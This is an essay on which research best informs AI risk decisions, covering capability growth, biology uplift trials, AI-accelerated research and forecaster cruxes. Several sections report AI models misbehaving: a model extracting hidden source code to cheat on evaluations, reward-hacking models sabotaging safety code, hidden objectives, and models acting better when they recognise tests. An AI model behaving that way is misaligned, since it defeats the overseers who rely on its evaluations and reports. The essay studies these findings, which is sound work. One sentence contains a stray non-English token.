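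*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found ten events that caused large, robust jumps across 38 trends, and 12 of the trends (32%) contained at least one. The team had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat the figure as a loose upper bound for technology in general. Grace wrote that jumps now seemed more common to her than before, though still not that common. She also noticed that the growth rate of 15 trends had changed sharply at some point, and that in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. If that pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress.

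Interpreting the data still took a lot of judgement. The telegraph was a huge advance for a message of 140 characters, but it sent text so slowly that anything over about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they were following the steeper curve that fits the earlier ships better.

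Applying the results to AI takes even more judgement. AI Impacts found 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, which suggests a 1% chance of one in the next decade for a given measure of AI. But 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. If the AI measure gets two new records a year, that suggests a chance of about 25% over the decade. Both estimates come from the same spreadsheet, and more research on past technologies would not settle whether a forecaster should count years or records.

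Grace also accepts that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems, would be strange enough that other technologies might be a poor guide to it. She thinks the historical record is more useful for judging whether such an explosion would arrive without warning. When Filan asked which of AI Impacts' outputs were most relevant to people working on AI risk, she named a list of arguments for and against sudden progress, which is mostly conceptual analysis.

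### How fast are capabilities growing?

To decide when its rules must be ready, a government needs to know how fast AI is improving. The foundation needs the same information to choose between programmes A and B.

The most widely used evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff time skilled people on a suite of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the suite, which raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded suite nearly saturated. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had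 a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite has too few tasks that long to distinguish a model with a 30-hour horizon from one with a 300-hour horizon.

Even below the ceiling, the estimated growth rate depends on the starting date. In METR's January figures, horizons doubled every 131 days when measured from 2023, or about 7-fold growth a year, but every 89 days when measured from 2024, or about 17-fold. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated roughly 10-fold growth a year from the same release and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027.

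Cheating also complicates measurement. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

In November, METR published its attempt to get past the ceiling in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring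 philosophical arguments.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts like METR's greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them.

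Naam and METR could probably agree on how fast models are improving at tasks a computer can mark. They disagree about how much this implies for messier work, and testing models on longer tasks of the same type would not resolve that. Testing them on a sample of real projects might, if both sides chose the projects before any model attempted them and experts judged the results without knowing who or what had produced them.

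### Does AI help novices do dangerous biology?

A laboratory has to decide how strong its safeguards on biological questions should be and whether it can safely publish a model's weights. Tests of biological knowledge helped with these decisions while models scored below experts. Once models overtook the experts, a high score became weak evidence of what a novice could do with the model's help.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading language models, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory but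 no instructions beyond the goals.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). On one of those tasks, growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also completed more of the intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

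So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. The team calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If someone thought no effect and a tripling were equally likely, learning only that the result was not significant should lower their credence in the tripling to about 22%, assuming a 5% false-alarm rate. With a doubling as the alternative, their credence in it should fall only to about 40%.

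This trial is also one of the few cases where researchers asked people in advance what the results would mean to them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. The median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to finish and put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. If a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% finished with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%. All the groups agreed that better results for novices would mean more risk.

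After seeing the actual results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2% and the spread of opinion narrowed. The respondents had also seen each other's forecasts by then, so the trial may not have caused all of the narrowing.

Results were very different for tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The two results are compatible if AI helps more with analysing a sequence than with keeping cells alive. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, adds that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask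 better questions and evaluate the answers.

Data could settle how much a given model helps a given group of people with given tasks, but not who the likely attackers are or how much help is too much. A laboratory that worries mainly about trained biologists could accept all the results of Hong's trial without changing anything. In a post on the trial's lessons, METR (2026) calls for pilot studies with experts, but expects them to be harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

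### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI systems are making AI research much faster, governments and laboratories have less time to prepare than past trends suggest, and may need to slow down or add controls. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models.

This index measures who does the work, not how quickly results arrive. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest in sequence at their usual pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower, if that 26% wasn't what was slowing research down.

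Outside evaluators have tried to measure the speed of AI research. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) examined whether the model would "dramatically" accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR conducted a longer investigation in November. It estimated that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

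Zvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. That is much harder to argue once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The estimate surprised some METR staff, and Zvi says it led many people to expect advanced AI sooner. The question of whether research has sped up therefore does well on the test, but outsiders can't check the answer because Anthropic redacted parts of the report, including the analysis of what might slow progress.

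Whether the process will feed on itself is a harder question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models it as a set of feedback loops. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%, and the strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI raises research output by 5%, and each 1% of extra output improves AI by 0.8%. The product is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the initial 10% improvement leads to another 4%, then 1.6%, and so on, for a total of about 17%. If the product were 1.2, each round would be larger than the last.

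Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation in September and found that the loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seemed to be strengthening. That finding is compatible with the rise in Anthropic's index and even with a doubling of speed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that speed alone can't settle the question, because progress can be fast without amplifying itself and can start amplifying itself before anyone sees it accelerate. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure the strength of the feedback, how well improvements carry over into the next system, the length of each development cycle and how quickly further progress gets harder.

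Here a model changed which data are worth collecting. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves one gap. AI might get better at AI research benchmarks without improving much at broader, economically valuable work, and a speed-up measured inside a laboratory could reflect either narrow or broad improvement.

### Does training produce systems with harmful goals?

The answer affects whether a laboratory should let a model work unsupervised, and whether a funder should pay for better training methods or for ways to contain models that have turned out badly. Researchers have studied the question by deliberately producing bad models and trying to detect hidden aims.

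In an experiment that Carlsmith cites, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Afterwards it gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The effect did not appear when the training examples included a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security. The purpose implied by the examples seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

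MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used a setup closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those cheats worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When asked to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but mostly didn't misbehave in other ways.

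In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which lacked that access, failed.

These experiments show that narrow training can produce broad misbehaviour. They provide much less evidence about how often it happens, because the researchers chose conditions that would make it likely. The 12% and 20% figures come from particular models and prompts and should not be applied to stronger systems.

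The mechanism is more likely to carry over to later models, since they also learn from tasks they can cheat on, as GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour shows. A more capable model might understand better what its developers want, but it might also hide its aims better, in which case the three teams' success would be a poor guide to future audits. Researchers could learn more by giving several generations of models the same flawed training and checking whether the misbehaviour spreads further in the more capable ones. Both sides could agree beforehand on what a rise or fall in that spread would mean.

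Two researchers could still disagree about the word "goal". When GPT-5.6 Sol extracts hidden source code, one sees a system that has the goal of getting a high score, and the other sees a habit that a different prompt would remove. METR notes that prompts can affect how often models cheat. Someone has to decide what would distinguish a goal from a habit, such as whether the behaviour persists when the prompt changes and the model has to reach the same result another way. Until then, both researchers will interpret each new example as support for their existing view.

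### Does good behaviour in tests predict behaviour in use?

Laboratories rely on tests to decide whether to release a model, so this question determines how much most of the other evidence is worth.

Suppose a model completes 10,000 test runs without a harmful act. If the tests are a random sample of real use, a laboratory can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. With 10 million uses a day, that still allows up to 3,000 harmful acts daily. Now suppose the model recognises some of the tests and always behaves well in those. If it recognises nine in ten, only 1,000 of the runs are informative and the limit rises to 30,000 a day, and if it recognises all of them, the runs set no limit.

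Models recognise many tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect accuracy scores 1, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

Recognising a test also affects a model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. But covert actions became rarer when the researchers编辑 added the thought that it was being tested to the model's written reasoning, and more common when they removed it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model noticing the tests more often.

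The obvious study compares the rate of bad behaviour in tests with the rate in monitored use. For frequent, visible failures, such as inventing a source or deleting the wrong file, both reviewers from the start of this section should accept the result. They would not accept it for a model that is waiting for a rare opportunity to do serious harm, because the second reviewer expects months of good behaviour in use from a dangerous model too. For that case, the reviewers need an argument about what such a model could conceal, or evidence that the model can't easily control, such as measurements of its internal workings. They would then have to agree on what the measurements mean.

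### What should count as an aligned system or an acceptable outcome?

Suppose a developer instructs its model to delete records that a court has asked for, and the model refuses. One observer calls this alignment, because the model acted ethically. Another calls it a failure of alignment, because a system that overrides its developer over a disagreement might one day do so when it is wrong. They agree about what the model did, so observing it further won't settle what "alignment" should mean. Developers still have to pick a meaning to train the next model.

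Defining a capability also takes conceptual work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a set of unfamiliar puzzles called ARC-AGI-3. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president suggested people might look back on Astra as the first artificial general intelligence. The foundation that runs the benchmark said a perfect score would not prove this, because closed puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world. It also found that Astra scored 62.7% with standard software rather than a version that relied on special features. A rerun could settle which score is the fairer comparison with other models, but not what "general intelligence" requires.

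The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than most evidence does. In a 2016 survey that Grace led, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at all tasks within 45 years. When asked instead about automating all occupations, they gave a 50% chance within about 120 years. Grace thought the two questions should have been roughly equivalent.

Surveys can still show what the public would tolerate, and experiments can show which definitions a developer can actually train a model to meet, which matters because a definition that nobody can implement is of limited use. But if a survey found that 70% of people would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe in exchange for cheaper medicine, that would not settle whether the other 30% should have a veto, or whether future people count. For this question, conceptual analysis has to come first. Researchers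 can apply each proposed definition to difficult cases, like the court records, and find out which verdicts its supporters are willing to accept.

### Where each kind of research buys most

| Question | Decision it affects | Best current evidence | Would opponents accept the same observation? | What data leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast are capabilities growing? | When rules and safeguards must be ready | METR's time horizons and data from real work | Yes for tasks a computer can mark | What progress on those tasks implies for open-ended work |
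| Does AI help novices do dangerous biology? | Safeguards and the release of weights | The trial by Hong and colleagues | Largely, if the trial is big enough | Who the attackers are and how much help is too much |
| Is AI speeding up AI research? | Whether to slow down or add controls | METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic | Yes for speed, if outsiders can see the data | Whether the process will sustain itself |
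| Does training produce harmful goals? | How much freedom to give a model | Experiments that induce or detect misbehaviour | Yes for whether it can happen | What counts as a goal, and how often stronger systems will have one |
| Does good behaviour in tests predict behaviour in use? | Whether to release a model | Studies of models that recognise tests | Only for frequent, visible failures | Rare failures and deliberate concealment |
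| What counts as aligned or acceptable? | What to train for and what to permit | Surveys and difficult cases | No | Most of the question |

The difference can be large even for a single decision. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is dangerous. Releasing the model is worth 10 units if it is safe and −30 if it is dangerous, so release has an expected value of 2. Holding it back is worth 0. A safety test flags 10% of safe models. It flags 90% of dangerous models if they don't recognise the test, but only 10% if they do, because they then behave like safe ones.

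The laboratory could improve on this by running the test enough times to eliminate chance errors, but that would still not catch a model that recognises the test. Alternatively, it could redesign the test so that no model can recognise it, which is partly conceptual work.

| Credence that models don't recognise the test | Value of the decision with the test | Gain from many more runs | Gain from a test models can't recognise |
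|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6.36 | 1.34 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

More data are worth over five times as much as more work on the test's design when the laboratory is confident in the test, but a third as much when it has serious doubts. The test, the model and the stakes are the same in both rows.

### How quickly data age

Hong's trial ended in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. Four new frontier models appeared while it was running, according to METR's post on the trial's lessons, and others had replaced the ones it tested before publication. In METR's January figures, time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. If models' usefulness in biology grew at that rate, which nobody has established, it would have risen about 2.6-fold between the trial's end and publication, and more than tenfold by November 2026.

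Some results go out of date much faster than others from the same study. The 5.2% success rate for people with AI was measured with models that few people still use. The finding that models did much better on written tests than novices did in the lab may hold for longer, though better interfaces could change it. The 6.6% success rate without AI should hardly go out of date, and later trials can use it as a baseline. AI Impacts' figures on cotton gins will be as good in 2040 as they are now.

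A study's results lose value as they age, and its price does not fully reflect this loss. Suppose a laboratory makes one release decision per generation of models, and a result is worth 1 unit to the first decision and half as much to each decision as to the one before. If the result is available immediately, it is worth 2 units. If it arrives two generations late, it misses the first two decisions and is worth only half a unit. A quick study can therefore easily be a better choice than a slower, slightly more accurate one.

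The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that laboratories can repeat for every model. Hong's trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some written biology benchmarks, and most of that was fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap. Staff time was scarcer than money, and the trial took a team of four more than a year.

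Regular trials would also let a laboratory release a model and tighten its safeguards later if the next trial went badly. The post accepts that this works only where a release is reversible and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A laboratory that had published a model's weights could not undo the release, even if a trial six months later went badly.

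## How far forecasters expect near-term evidence to move them

Forecasters in the survey about Hong's trial had to say in advance how a given result would change their estimate of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute asked similar questions about AI risk as a whole in two projects, mostly in 2022 and 2023. It looked for events before 2030 that would change people's minds about whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100. Even the most informative of these events would be expected to change most people's estimates only a little.

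*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2022 tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on short-range questions, spent four months discussing threats to human survival. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's forecasts much.

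### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more support. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that it recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 researchers worried about AI. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

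For eight weeks, participants read background material, argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

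Events outside the discussions caused some of this small movement. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to the risk.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. When the institute asked for the best arguments on each side, both groups described their opponents' case well. The sceptics knew that the concerned group feared AI systems would seek power whatever their goals, and the concerned group knew that the sceptics thought killing every human would be extremely hard.

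### A score for movement in belief

The participants and the institute's staff suggested about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the institute turned the most promising into precise questions. For each one, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and their estimate of the risk if it did. The institute then calculated what their estimate should be if it didn't. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25%, thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening, and would lower their estimate to 6.2% if it did. Their estimate if it didn't must be (25% − 0.2 × 6.2%) / 0.8, or 29.7%, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average 25%.

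McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, the report on the institute's other project, give the formula that both projects used to score a question. With U for the catastrophe and c for the event:

Score = P(c) · D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) · D(P(U | not c), P(U))

D measures how far a new probability p is from an old one q, and is called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

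D(p, q) = p · log(p / q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The institute calls this score "value of information", but it measures how far someone expects their belief to move, whether or not any decision depends on that belief. "Belief score" is a less confusing name.

A question gets the highest possible score if its answer would settle whether the catastrophe will happen. This maximum is the entropy of the forecast, a standard measure of uncertainty, and equals −P(U) · log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) · log(1 − P(U)). Dividing a question's score by the maximum gives the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that they expect the answer to remove.

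Expressing D as a percentage of its maximum makes a big difference for people who start near zero. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic score partly because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But D is nearly nine times larger for the second move. The first move scores higher only as a percentage of the maximum, at about 4.9% against 0.8%.

They illustrate typical results with two invented forecasters. The last two rows apply the formula to their figures, using logarithms to base 10.

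| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Present estimate of the risk | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the event happens | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Belief score | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Share of the maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

These shares are close to what the real participants expected from their own best question. The median was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

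### When a change in belief changes a decision

Suppose a government could adopt a policy that costs 1 unit and would prevent a catastrophe that costs 100 units. The policy is worth adopting if the probability of catastrophe is above 1%. The sceptic in the table puts it at exactly 1%, so she is indifferent. If the event happens, her estimate rises to 3.37% and the policy has an expected net benefit of 2.37 units. If it doesn't, she rejects the policy. Knowing whether the event happens before choosing therefore gives her a 20% chance of gaining 2.37 units, which is worth about 0.47 units.

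The concerned forecaster's estimate would move much further than hers, but the answer is worth nothing to him because he would adopt the policy whether his estimate ended up at 6.2% or 29.7%.

If the policy cost 10 units, it would be worth adopting only at probabilities above 10%. The concerned forecaster would now drop the policy if the event happened, while the sceptic would reject the policy whether or not it happened.

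| Cost of the policy | Adopt it if the risk is above | Decision value for the concerned forecaster | Decision value for the sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1% | 0 | 0.47 |
| 10 units | 10% | 0.76 | 0 |
| 50 units | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The belief scores are the same in every row, and they can understate a question's value. With the cheapest policy, a perfect forecast has an expected value (EVPI) of 0.99 units for the sceptic, and a question that removes less than a tenth of her uncertainty gives her almost half of that.

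The institute also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the median estimates were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics. One sceptic remarked that a 1% chance and a 25% chance should lead to the same policy, since both are far too high. If a policy would be the same at either group's estimate, closing the gap between them would have no value for that decision.

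A belief score is still useful when nobody yet knows which decisions will come up. It gives a funder a list of questions that might matter, and the funder then has to check how each answer would change what anyone does.

### What each side wanted to know

The two groups would learn most from different events. The table gives the median share of the maximum belief score for some of the questions about what will happen by 2030.

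| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% |
| At least two major powers are formally at war for a year | 2.04% | 0% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about it accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
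| The median superforecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |
| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 0% | 0% |

The concerned group cared most about alignment. A theoretical solution to it would lower their median estimate from 25% to 2%. The median sceptic gave such a solution the same 5% chance but would not change their estimate if one appeared. Sceptics wanted evidence that AI had caused harm or had the means to. For example, their median estimate would rise about tenfold if an AI system swung a democratic election on its own initiative.

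Each group's best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. A funder can't commission that as a study, because a change of mind would only indicate that some other evidence or argument had appeared. It would be more useful to ask those alignment researchers and superforecasters what would persuade them.

Learning the answers to some popular questions would not change the forecast of the median person in either group. Two examples are whether the American economy will grow by at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether AI systems will be required to undergo testing. A laboratory planning its releases could still gain a lot from knowing whether a testing requirement was coming.

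The institute asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. For the concerned group, this question scored 8.9% of the maximum, higher than any question about 2030. But forecasters disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk. Across both groups, ten said it would raise their estimate, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign that people could control very powerful systems, and others as a sign that dangerous systems were close.

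### The leading crux

The question most likely to reduce disagreement was whether tests for dangerous capabilities would, by the end of 2030, lead METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project to conclude that leading AI models can devise ways to replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, some version of this question would produce more agreement than any other question about 2030.

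Rosenberg and colleagues work through the median pair, to whom they give the names Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present estimate of the risk | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

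The institute averaged the two gaps using a 22% chance of a positive finding, which combines Blake's and Yael's probabilities. It calculated that learning the answer would reduce their disagreement by 5.35%, and put the new gap at 21.48 points. The 5.35% comes from the logarithmic measure, but averaging the gaps in the table gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of one percentage point, or 4.6%.

If evaluators found the abilities, Yael would become more worried and Blake would barely react, so the gap between them would widen. The expected agreement comes from the other case, where years pass without such a finding and Yael becomes a little less worried. The median sceptic would react more strongly to a positive finding than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

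Yael should expect the gap to stay about the same. By her own probabilities, her average future estimate is 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4%, which is the 22.9% she started with. Every consistent forecaster's average future estimate equals their current one, since anyone who expected to become less worried on average should already be less worried. Because Blake's estimate hardly moves, the expected gap is still 22.7 points by Yael's probabilities, but it is 20.9 points by Blake's because he thinks a negative result is more likely than she does.

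Some concerned participants would take a positive finding as good news, because it would mean evaluators were competent enough to catch the problem in time. Others thought the shorter timelines it implied would outweigh that reassurance.

### Questions from expert interviews

The institute's other project tested whether experts could suggest better questions. Between May 2022 and October 2023, staff interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate. The result is a "conditional tree", in which each event is a branching point and each branch ends with a new estimate of the risk.

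Staff turned the suggestions from the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute judging each one, and later spent about 20 minutes per question on 13 of them and on ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews had belief scores nine times as high on average as those from the websites (p = .025; a difference this large would be unlikely if the two kinds were equally informative). For questions about later decades, the scores were 11 times as high, but the difference was not statistically significant.

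The comparison favours the interview questions, because most of those in the final survey had already done well in a first round of ratings, while the institute had chosen the website questions for their popularity. Nobody had written the website questions to be informative about extinction, and some were about chess and films. The ninefold difference is also between small numbers, since the interview questions about 2030 averaged only 1.2% of the maximum.

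One person can also produce a high average in a group of eight. The top question about 2030 was whether AI systems would shut many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs. It averaged 3.55% of the maximum, but one superforecaster's score was 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. That superforecaster thought the event had a 0.5% chance of happening and would raise the risk from 0.1% to 10%.

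McCaslin and colleagues also asked 11 concerned experts to rate some of the questions, and four to six answered each one. The results resembled those of the adversarial collaboration. Both the experts and the superforecasters valued questions about concrete harm, such as AI shutting people out of ordinary life, but only the experts put much value on questions about alignment. The experts' top question was whether the world would still lack an aligned, generally capable AI system in 2070. It scored 14.7% of the maximum among the experts and 0.4% among the superforecasters.

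The experts also expected to learn far more from later events. Their average was 0.6% of the maximum for questions about 2030 and 5.9% for those about 2040 to 2070. By 2070, however, most of the decisions the answers could inform will have been made.

### Why one question moves people so little

Arithmetic explains part of this. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever rise above 1%. This limits how many percentage points the sceptics could expect to move, but it doesn't explain why their scores were low as a share of the maximum.

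The institute suggests that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would greatly reduce their disagreement, because if one existed they would already disagree less. That is plausible but not necessarily true. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the risk of extinction at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob 44%. Learning whether it happens would remove 99% of their disagreement. The real participants had no question like that, because they disagreed about both which events would happen and what those events would mean.

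Several answers together could change forecasts more than any one of them. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven of the superforecasters about combinations of four events: AI shutting people out of ordinary life, cheap extinction-level pathogens, developers having to disable a power-seeking AI, and AI causing a million deaths without an effective response. If all four happened, their average estimate of the risk would be 10.7 times as high. If none did, it would fall to 0.3 times its present level. The adversarial collaboration did not ask about combinations, so its figure of about 5% does not set an upper limit on how far evidence before 2030 could move forecasters.

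Better questions might also help. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with different aims would all tend to seek resources and resist shutdown. Yet a question about four published demonstrations of this tendency scored zero, partly because some participants thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce. The later question about evaluators addressed a similar issue and became the leading crux. Participants had only about ten minutes for most questions, which left little time to think through what an event would imply.

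Differences in worldview probably matter more. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to arguments with several steps, in which errors can easily accumulate. Over a thousand years the groups were much closer, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. People who expect the danger centuries from now have little reason to change their minds because of what happens by 2030.

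Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation for the 2022 tournament's results, which is that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions that wouldn't be settled in their lifetimes. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. This explanation fits the results but doesn't establish what participants were thinking, and it isn't evidence about which side is right.

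These explanations call for different research. If the questions were poor, a funder should pay for better ones. If people disagree about what events would mean, as they did over economic growth, the funder should pay for conceptual analysis before collecting the data. The institute's results give some support to both explanations, but little reason to expect that more hours of general debate would help.

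### Since 2023

AI has reached at least one milestone from the 2022 tournament earlier than both groups of forecasters expected. The superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The participants in the 2023 study gave little reason to treat this as support for the experts' view of extinction. The institute asked them what it would mean if AI solved new mathematical problems. The median belief score was zero for the sceptics and 0.29% of the maximum for the concerned group, whose median estimate of the risk would fall slightly if this happened. The institute leaves open how far accuracy about 2030 should count as evidence of accuracy about 2100.

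The leading crux resolves "yes" only if an evaluator concludes by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. An incident in which AI agents escaped from a test or broke into a computer system would be relevant, but would not be enough for a "yes".

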